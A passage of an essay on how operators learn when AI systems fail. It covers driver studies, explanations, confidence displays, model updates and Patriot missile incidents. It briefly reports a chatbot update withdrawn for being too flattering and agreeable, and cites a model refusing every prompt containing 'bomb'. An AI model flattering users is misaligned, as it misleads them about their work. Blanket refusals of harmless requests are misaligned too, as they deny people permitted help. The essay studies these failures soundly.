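| Unsure and often wrong | 7 | 51.6% | 71.1% | −11.2 |

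The researchers grouped owners by their final scores, so anyone who had a good day on the last test was more likely to land in a group that seemed to have improved. The changes therefore don't show that ownership teaches some people and confuses others. The third row is worrying regardless, because after half a year with the car, about a third of the owners were nearly as confident as the best-informed group but got a third of the answers wrong. Asking drivers whether they understand the system wouldn't have identified these owners.

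Twenty-seven of the owners then took the same simulated drive as the drivers in the 2020 study. Their test scores were higher than those of the drivers given basic instructions in that study and lower than those of the drivers given detailed information. They responded to the drifting car about as fast as the detailed group, but significantly more slowly than that group to the motorcycle. Their reactions to the work zone did not differ significantly from either group's.

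Six months of ownership therefore seems to teach less than a lesson during one laboratory visit. However, this compares different people in different studies, and the screening had given the detailed group a head start. The amount of teaching that group received is also open to interpretation, since Carney and colleagues call it "extensive training".

Carney and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers came to understand a system more realistically once they used it, whatever they had believed at first. In one of these, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers correct, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control before they drove with it. Drivers given an incomplete description lost trust when they ran into problems they hadn't been told about, while drivers who knew about the problems in advance did not. Developers therefore have a practical reason to disclose limits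 that drivers are certain to discover anyway.

Drivers can correct only the beliefs that they get to test on the road. In a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues, also described by Carney and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. They learned most on the first drive and little after the fifth, when they had driven about 115 miles. By then they seemed less aware of limits they hadn't observed. In the AutonoDrive study, too, false beliefs remained after uneventful driving.

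Trattner's theory includes a formula that shows how a warning could wear off like this. It concerns people who use an AI assistant and learn after each answer whether it was right. Their estimate of its reliability is a weighted average of what they heard at the start and what they have seen since:

estimated reliability = (*κ* × *ρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Here *ρ*₀ is the reliability operators were told, *κ* is the weight they give that statement, counted in answers, *n* is the number of answers they have seen, and *m* is the number that were right. Suppose an operator is told that an assistant is right 90% of the time, and gives this as much weight as ten answers. If she then sees 20 correct answers in a row, as about one operator in eight will, her estimate rises to (9 + 20)/30, or 97%.

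Now suppose she began with a practice session of ten answers, five of them wrong. Her estimate falls to 70%, and after the same 20 correct answers it rises to only 85%. The practice has kept her cautious, but she now underrates the assistant and may make needless checks. A trainer should therefore tell her that the session contained far more failures than she will see at work. Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations. The model also treats reliability as a single number, but an operator who has learned that the assistant fails on one kind of question can keep checking those questions while trusting it on the rest.

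### Why cruise control is an easy case

This kind of training would probably work less well for a learned system than it did in the driver studies. Engineers had specified what adaptive cruise control should respond to, so the researchers could list its main limits and expect them to stay the same. A driver can also see a motorcycle or a row of cones without help, so if she knows the system may miss them, she knows when to take over.

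*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes very different errors in generative AI. It calls them "local" and "opaque" because a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A change of wording or formatting can be enough to cause the error, so users may have no equivalent of the motorcycle to look out for.

The simulated cruise control was also unusually consistent. Its programmers made it ignore the motorcycle every time, so one drive was enough to demonstrate the failure. If a learned system misses one motorcycle in ten, a driver who meets five in practice has a 59% chance of seeing no failure, which would probably reassure them. Even after 20, the chance is 12%. A trainer for such a system has to replay failures that really happened, rather than just let people try it out.

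Carney and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when their simulated system reacted inconsistently to two events in the drive, a fast car merging from a side road and a slow lorry on a curve. They left both events out of the analysis because they couldn't make sense of how drivers had responded. That was reasonable in a study of cruise control, but it means the results exclude the two events in which the system behaved most like a learned one.

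The tests also resembled the lessons. The detailed group had learned about the system's limits in various situations. The written test then had questions on whether the system would detect motorcycles away from the centre of the lane and whether it would react to objects such as construction cones, and the drive included a motorcycle and a work zone. The results show that drivers can turn a specific warning into a faster reaction, whereas people in many other experiments learned a fact and didn't use it. We can't tell from this how drivers would cope with a failure that was in neither the lesson nor the quiz.

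A hospital could still use the method. It could search its records for patients whose sepsis scores were misleading and replay their first hours to nurses, mixed with those of patients whose scores were sound. It should include several patients for each kind of failure, since nurses can rarely tell from one example how widely a rule applies. The hospital should use real failures wherever it can, because an invented one might teach nurses to expect a mistake the model never makes.

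*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combines the two approaches by giving second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before an exercise with a chatbot. To compare the approaches, an employer could randomly divide its operators into three equal groups. One would take a general course, one would spend the same number of hours practising on their own system's failures, and one would do some of each. The employer could then test everyone on failures from the practice sessions, failures left out of those sessions, and correct outputs. Practice should do much better on the failures it covered. The general course has its best chance of outperforming practice on the failures left out, because its advice to check the output applies even to failures nobody has listed.

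## Explanations and warnings shown during use

A nurse who practises with examples of misleading sepsis scores in January may forget by June which patients had them. Developers can reduce this problem by putting what they know on the screen. For example, software can check for a blood count each time it shows a score, and warn the nurse only when the count is missing. The screen can also show information about her current patient, whereas a lesson covers only the kinds of patient its author thought of.

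A message can explain an output, estimate how likely the output is to be right, or warn that the input is unlike the data the system learned from. In a novel condition, these messages can provide different information, and any of them can fail.

### Reasons, reliability and unfamiliar inputs

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine an analyst who uses a classifier to identify enemy vehicles in camera images. The classifier has learned to rely on camouflage patterns. When it identifies one vehicle, the screen highlights the camouflage as the reason. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, so she doubts the answer. Seeing the reason lets her use her knowledge of the enemy's camouflage, which the developers lacked, to spot a failure they may never have known about.

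This works only if the classifier used the highlighted feature. Tomsett and colleagues note that some methods of explaining neural networks fail basic checks. Highlighting can also fail when the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern. The classifier's internal features may mean nothing for an image so unlike its training data. An explanation based on them could then be meaningless too, though it would look much like any other.

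A reliability estimate is usually a percentage, which can hide two kinds of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a picture that doesn't show the parts that distinguish two vehicles. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having seen no vehicles like this one. A method called evidential learning separates them by giving each possible answer a number, *α*, that grows with the evidence for it. With two types of vehicle:

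probability of type 1 = *α*₁ / (*α*₁ + *α*₂)

uncertainty from lack of evidence = 2 / (*α*₁ + *α*₂)

If both numbers are 50, the probability is 50% and the second figure is 0.02. The classifier has plenty of relevant evidence, but it points both ways, so the analyst needs a better picture. If both numbers are 1, the probability is still 50%, but the second figure is 1, its maximum. The classifier has no evidence, and the analyst should ignore its output. She could not distinguish these two cases if the screen showed only "50%".

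Developers check a classifier's confidence percentages against past cases. If it was right in 90% of the cases where it gave 90% confidence, that figure is well calibrated for cases of that kind. The figure may not hold for new kinds of cases, and a classifier can give a high percentage for an object unlike any in its training data.

An unfamiliar-input alarm measures how far an input is from the training data. It could alert nurses when a patient who seems ordinary to them is unlike those the model was trained on, a difference they can't see for themselves. But it can detect only differences in the data the system receives. If an enemy paints a familiar pattern on a new vehicle, the image may be too similar to the training images to trigger the alarm.

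Alarms can also be too frequent. Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. The system may still handle some of those 90 unfamiliar inputs correctly. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong will probably start to ignore the alarm, unless responding to it takes very little effort.

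### DARPA's explainable AI programme

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the US defence research agency DARPA describes the aim of its work on explanation as machine-learning systems that "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions a user might ask, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

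By 2021 the programme's user studies had involved about 12,700 people, most of whom took part without supervision, for instance online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, a DARPA official, reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable for edge cases. These findings are encouraging, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the studies covered very different systems.

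In one study, radiologists saw example X-rays that explained how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. As with the Allegheny screeners who guessed scores, being able to predict the algorithm's answer doesn't mean they knew when it was wrong.

One of the programme's teams also encountered systems that nobody could usefully explain. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe training an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player colours in a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed skilful, sometimes turning into a side street just before an enemy reached it. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which implies the agent would have kept going if the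 enemy hadn't been there.

One team couldn't get sensible explanations of a game-playing agent from its software, and eventually suspected that the problem was the agent. When the team removed enemies or coloured in part of the board beforehand, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. The explanation "It went west to avoid the enemy" would have sounded right to a player, but it would have given her false expectations of how the agent would act on any altered board. An explanation can apply to a new situation only if what the system has learned also applies there.

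The developers' best remedy may then be to change the training. Using a game designed to vary, Druce and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 variants, an agent using one learning method could handle 90% of new variants, while an agent using another could handle 80%. The first agent would surprise its users less often, even without an explanation.

The team had more success with the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could choose when to let an AI help them, so knowing its strengths and weaknesses was useful. After studying explanations of the AI's actions, players understood it better and got better results with it. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations. However, players read the explanations while reviewing recorded games, because the AI was too complex to explain during play. The result therefore supports using explanations for training more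 than showing them during a task.

### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot can produce an explanation of any answer in seconds, whether or not the explanation is accurate. In a January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, 28 volunteers became much more confident in their predictions of a model's answers after reading such explanations (4.38 out of 5, up from 3.21), but their predictions were hardly more accurate. The study used yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Volunteers saw a question, the answer from a "robot" (OpenAI's GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasoning. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

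The results varied with the type of follow-up question, each of which the researchers tested with 100 questions:

| Change in the follow-up question | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" becomes "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A key term becomes a related one | 76% | 80% |
| The question includes extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| An assumption no longer holds | 36% | 40% |
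| GPT-3.5 wrote the new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote the new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote the new question | 58% | 58% |
| All types together | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, though some of that rise may have come from considering the same question a second time. On follow-ups that overturned an assumption, people did worse than random guessing, with or without the explanation.

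The volunteers' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, and helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed. One volunteer read that something would happen "if all conditions align", saw that a condition had changed, and couldn't tell whether the robot would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the robot would classify police work as dangerous. An operator facing new conditions is in much the same position, because the explanation on her screen concerns the conditions the system has assumed.

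### More favourable results

Mayne and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in February 2026. They had 18 language models make and explain judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a patient who differed from the first in at most two respects, such as age. Explanations from all 18 models raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 4 to 11 percentage points.

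The test cases were familiar ones with one or two details changed, where an explanation that names the deciding factor is especially useful. The benefit was greatest for diabetes and smallest for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it had the car swerve away from the women and into the men. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure, being an average, may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

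They also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. These substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of the models' own explanations, so most of what the predictors learned was probably what a sensible reasoner would consider relevant. That is useful as long as the system reasons sensibly, but operators most need help when it doesn't.

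*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, reached similar results. It tested explanations of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, again with a language model as predictor. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterward added only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word added almost nothing. Having a language model rewrite the evidence in more fluent prose added only about 2 points. Reasoning from one model also helped predict other models' answers, though less well. For developers, these results favor showing the relevant passage over polishing the explanation.

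Tools that read a model's internal activity are an alternative to relying on the model's own explanation of its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on unexpected behaviour found mainly in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

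Training the models worked better. Karvonen and colleagues taught models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to prompts from a source not used in training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanations in training by how well an outsider can use them to predict its behaviour. It gives the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. A user who knew about this policy could predict every refusal, even though the policy is a poor one.

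### A traffic light from three other models

A reliability estimate can help people who cannot predict the model's behavior. Qazi and colleagues had found that planted errors lowered the scores of physicians trained in AI. They then tested a warning in a trial they posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with at least ten hours of instruction in language models worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

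Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three faulty cases, the average gain on those cases was about 15 points.

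The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't direct attention to the faulty ones, so the light may have accounted for most of the effect.

The light's rating was the average from three language models of different families, so it could be misleading if all three made the same mistake. Suppose each model misses 20% of errors, and the light wrongly turns green only when all three miss the same error. If their misses are independent, the light will wrongly turn green for 0.2³, or 0.8%, of errors. But if all three miss the same 10% of errors, and their other misses are independent, it will wrongly turn green for about 10% of errors, even though each model still misses only 20%.

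Models from different companies could plausibly make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. In early 2020, for example, three models trained on medical writing from before COVID-19 could have agreed on the wrong diagnosis. The trial may also have overstated how well the light would work in practice, because the errors were planted. Other models might spot a planted error more easily than one that ChatGPT made itself and that they were also prone to make.

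A hospital could test for this by collecting real errors and counting how often all three models miss them. It should also label the green light with what it means, "Three other models found no problem", rather than "accurate", because a physician who reads "accurate" may stop checking.

### From the screen to the diagnosis

Radiologists already use AI to read scans, and several experiments have measured how they respond to its advice, with mixed results for explanations. Cau (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive on whether explanations that highlight important features make users more accurate or less likely to over-rely on AI.

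*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reports one of the more favourable experiments. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

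Spitzer and colleagues' other results give little support for their conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 31% with the plain diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, and it got 80% of the cases right with this reasoning and 75% without it. On the cases where its advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. When shown a list of five possible diagnoses, radiologists followed wrong advice 63% to 80% of the time.

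Explanations can also make people accept advice faster without making them more careful. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with a simulated AI. Some of its explanations were local, such as a box around the suspicious area, and others showed similar X-rays from earlier cases.

| AI advice | Physicians correct with a local explanation | Physicians correct with similar X-rays |
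|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians shown local explanations agreed with the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. These explanations would give better average accuracy if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind of explanation protected physicians from wrong advice. A box in the wrong place can also draw attention away from the real problem.

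Experience gives some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

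Radiologists can also use a correct probability badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists first studied the AI's record and 50 examples of its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, but worsened them when it gave an intermediate probability. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their estimates.

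Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. The researchers' model is:

log(odds after) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(odds before)

The odds before are the radiologist's own, and *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should change them. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would adjust *L* for any information that she and the AI had both seen. The radiologists' behaviour fitted *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.87, without that adjustment.

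For example, suppose one patient in ten has a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI also gives 40%, because of the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she will think it multiplies the odds by six, since 2/3 is six times 1/9. With full weight on both her own assessment and the AI's, she would end up at 80%. With the radiologists' actual weights, she ends up at 53%, because giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting.

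The radiologists' estimates rose on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse. They had been told that the AI used only the X-ray, but they also needed to know how to account for that. An interface could help by asking for the radiologist's estimate first and then showing how much the AI's prediction should change it, though this experiment didn't test that.

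Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Their rule divides cases using the AI's own probability. If a patient had a novel condition, the AI could give a wrong prediction with high probability, and the rule could then send the case to the AI without a radiologist's review. A hospital that adopted the rule would need an alarm that runs first and sends unfamiliar X-rays to a person.

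## Keeping operators' knowledge current after deployment

An operator's knowledge of a system's mistakes is useful only while the system keeps making the same ones. Developers retrain learned systems to improve them, but a retrained system can fail on cases that the old one handled well. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors, so she keeps trusting its predictions for those patients.

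### When a more accurate system gives worse results

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score. Of the cases the old model got right, it is the share that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88. The new model corrects 14 of the old model's 20 errors but gets 6 cases wrong that the old one got right. It is still right on 74 of the old model's 80 correct cases, so compatibility is 92.5%. An operator who trusted the old model on exactly those 80 cases now encounters six errors among them. The 14 corrections don't help her yet, because she still decides those cases herself.

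If she is right on 90% of the cases she decides herself, she and the old model together got 98 out of 100 cases right (80 plus 18). After the update they get 92, six fewer than before, even though the model has improved by eight percentage points. Once she has learned exactly where the new model fails, they will get about 99, a gain of less than one case over their result with the old model.

A compatibility score of 92.5% isn't much better than chance here. If the new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's, the score would be about 88%, the same as the new model's accuracy. The lowest possible score is 85%, which would occur if all 12 of the new model's errors were among the 80 cases the old one got right. Developers should therefore report the score together with both models' accuracy.

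The compatibility score counts all new errors, including those in cases that a particular operator always checks. Bansal and colleagues also define a less demanding "local" compatibility, which requires the new model to be right only in cases where a particular user trusted the old one and it was right. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them believes, but a hospital could count the new errors among the kinds of patients for whom its nurses usually accept the model's score.

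### Updating Marvin

Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin to study how people cope with updates. Each player judged 150 objects, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin made errors on the same kinds of object as before. For another, those kinds became narrower, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. For the third, Marvin began to fail on some objects it had previously judged correctly.

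Players did better after a compatible update to Marvin than they would have with no update. Players whose updated Marvin made new kinds of error did worse than those whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

The game's payments help explain why. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for having the answer computed independently. A player who accepted every verdict would average nothing per object before the update and 1 cent after it. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents before and could reach 3.4 after. People who know a system well therefore have the least to gain from a more accurate version, and the most to lose if it starts making errors in different cases.

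Relearning can also be slow. In Bansal and colleagues' other study of the game, the player who worked out that Marvin failed on small circles made most of her wrong decisions in about the first 45 rounds, even though she saw the result of each decision immediately. The doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a patient comes back. Players also scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed one. An update that adds an exception can therefore make a system more accurate but harder to learn.

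The game probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the researchers assigned the correct answers at random so that players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. A doctor who hasn't heard of the update can sometimes still tell from the patient that a prediction makes no sense.

### Training the new model to keep old successes

Ordinary retraining does little to protect what operators know. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, for three tasks with serious consequences. These are the averages over 500 runs for logistic regression (weighted-sum) models:

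| Prediction | AUC of the old model | AUC of the new model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Whether a borrower will default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |

Small neural networks scored between 53% and 76%. A model's AUC can improve while many of its yes-or-no answers change from right to wrong. Developers rarely get 25 times as much data between versions, so a routine update would probably change fewer answers.

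The researchers propose changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The usual loss, *L*, is large when the new model gives the right answer a low probability. They add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

total loss = *L* + *λ* × *D*

*D* equals *L* if the old model got the case right, and zero if it didn't. With *λ* set to 1, the new model's mistakes count double on cases the old model got right, and with *λ* at 0, the old model has no effect on training. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's answers, but this pushed it towards the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

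Raising *λ* made the new models more compatible. Up to a point this reduced accuracy only a little, but high compatibility could reduce it a good deal. Whether the lost accuracy is worth it depends on how well operators knew the old model. If nurses had never learned where it failed, they have little knowledge to protect and would be better off with the more accurate version. A developer can test whether they know the old model's failures before updating it.

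### What a change notice should contain

Even a fairly compatible update introduces some errors, and operators need to hear about them before they use the new version. The developer can find these errors without knowing why the model changed, by running both versions on the same cases and listing the ones that only the new version gets wrong. The developer should then look for a trigger for these errors that operators can recognise. If the new errors have nothing visible in common, the developer should tell operators that they can no longer rely on their old rule for when to trust the model without extra checking.

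For the imaginary pedestrian-detection software, a notice to safety drivers might look like this:

| Part of the notice | What it tells the driver |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 5 replaces version 4 on Monday |
| New failures | It missed 6 of 80 people pushing bicycles at night. Version 4 detected all 80. Be ready to brake for them |
| Corrected failures | It detected people in pale coats in all 30 trials in light fog. Its miss rate could still be near 10%, so keep watching for them |
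| Unchanged limits | Take over as fog thickens |
| Not tested again | Snow, and people carrying umbrellas |
| What to do about surprises | Take over, note the time and place, and call the test office |

Update notices should describe new failures before corrections, because a driver who doesn't know about a new failure may hit a cyclist, while missing a correction only leaves the driver watching more carefully than necessary. The summary "Improved pedestrian detection" would be true of this update but could make drivers less careful around bicycles.

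Drivers also have to act on a notice after reading it, and a driver with months of practice on version 4 has habits to unlearn. The company could have drivers practise on recordings of the new failures before Monday, then test them on different recordings. It could also give version 5 to a few drivers first and keep version 4 available in case they report worse problems.

### Language models that change on someone else's computer

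Many businesses use language models that run on the maker's servers, so the maker decides when to replace them. Makers usually offer dated versions, which they promise not to change, and a general name, which they redirect to newer versions. A business that uses the general name may get a new model without doing anything. One that chooses a dated version can keep the same model for longer, but makers eventually retire dated versions, usually after weeks or months of notice.

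People who use an ordinary chatbot have even less control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who had learned to treat the chatbot's praise as a sign of good work would have had no warning that it had become a less reliable sign.

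A hospital can't learn from a developer's release notes how a new model will handle the hospital's own discharge letters. It should therefore use a dated version of the model, keep a set of past letters with known answers, and run both the current and new versions on them several times before switching, because a single run could miss a drop in consistency. The hospital must also repeat the check when it changes its instructions to the model or the documents it supplies, since either change can affect where errors occur even if the model stays the same.

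### Keeping expertise near the operator

Notices work better if someone nearby understands them and can tell when they are incomplete. Roff and Danks doubt that soldiers can justifiably trust autonomous weapons under present arrangements. They suggest adding a specialist handler, training the weapon together with its unit, and creating a new process for developing and buying weapons, and they think all three may be necessary.

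A handler would get to know one system as a dog handler knows a dog. But an update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, so the handler should get each new version before the rest of the unit and have the authority to delay it. Armies would also have to keep handlers in the job for long enough. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot, a US Army air defence system, on and off since the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that routine Army personnel practices move Patriot crews out of hands-on work before they become truly proficient.

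Training the weapon with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, would let every soldier see how it behaves and show the developers how soldiers respond. But if a substantially different version arrived just before a mission, some of that training would be out of date. Commanders may therefore sometimes do better to keep an older version whose faults their soldiers know.

Changing how armies develop and buy weapons is meant to give everyone involved an understanding of the system and its uses. Hawley calls the usual American process an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and most serious testing comes when the system is nearly finished. By then there is seldom time or money to change the design in response to what testers learn about operators. He recommends having expert operators try out prototypes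 while developers can still change the design.

Developers can also work alongside users after the system is in service. In Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, developers worked with soldiers during exercises and revised the software based on what they saw. A developer who is present can notice that a soldier has misread the screen, which the soldier would not report as a fault. Public accounts of Maven mostly describe how quickly the software improved. They don't compare soldiers who had developers nearby with soldiers who didn't, so they are weak evidence that the arrangement helps people predict the software's mistakes. It may even make prediction harder, because the software changes more often.

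Few organisations could afford a developer in every ward or vehicle. Epic, for example, couldn't station one in each of the 731 hospitals that use its sepsis model. A hospital could instead train one nurse per shift to try new versions, answer colleagues' questions and speak to the developers regularly.

### What Patriot's testers knew

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Engineers had written the rules Patriot used to decide whether a radar track was an aircraft or a missile, so they could inspect those rules in a way that developers of a learned system usually can't. The lessons that still apply to learned systems concern what testers found, how little of it reached the crews, and what everyone assumed the crews would do.

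There had been plenty of warning about problems with the Patriot air defence system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that the radio system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had performed badly in many training exercises. Hawley had also warned about the human problems of automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper.

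Hawley found that information about the misclassifications hadn't reached the crews' training, tactics or standing procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army overconfident, and afterwards it shortened training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Crews practised fixed routines and learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

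### Two aircraft

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification system had failed and that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were broad. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation among the contributing factors.

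As a safeguard, commanders then kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody had taken a second look. Later in the war, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile it had been sent to hit and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

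Hawley writes that the tactical director either didn't know the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. The safeguard had changed what a familiar order did, much as an update can change what a familiar score means. A change notice could have covered this in one sentence: "In automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready may fire it at once." Since people forget such warnings under pressure, a separate control for firing would have been safer.

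An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers that an unfair judgment made in hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what they were trained to do.

Hawley has a stake in his account, which partly vindicates his own warnings, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about training. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews engaged nine ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system dangerously misread one observation in 500,000, a million observations would produce two such errors on average.

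The board also blamed the identification system and poor data links between units, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Better training couldn't have removed these causes. A crew that knew all about Patriot's misclassifications would still have had only seconds to decide and little outside information. The board judged the missile defence itself a substantial success, as all nine missiles were engaged and none caused damage or deaths.

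### What changed afterwards

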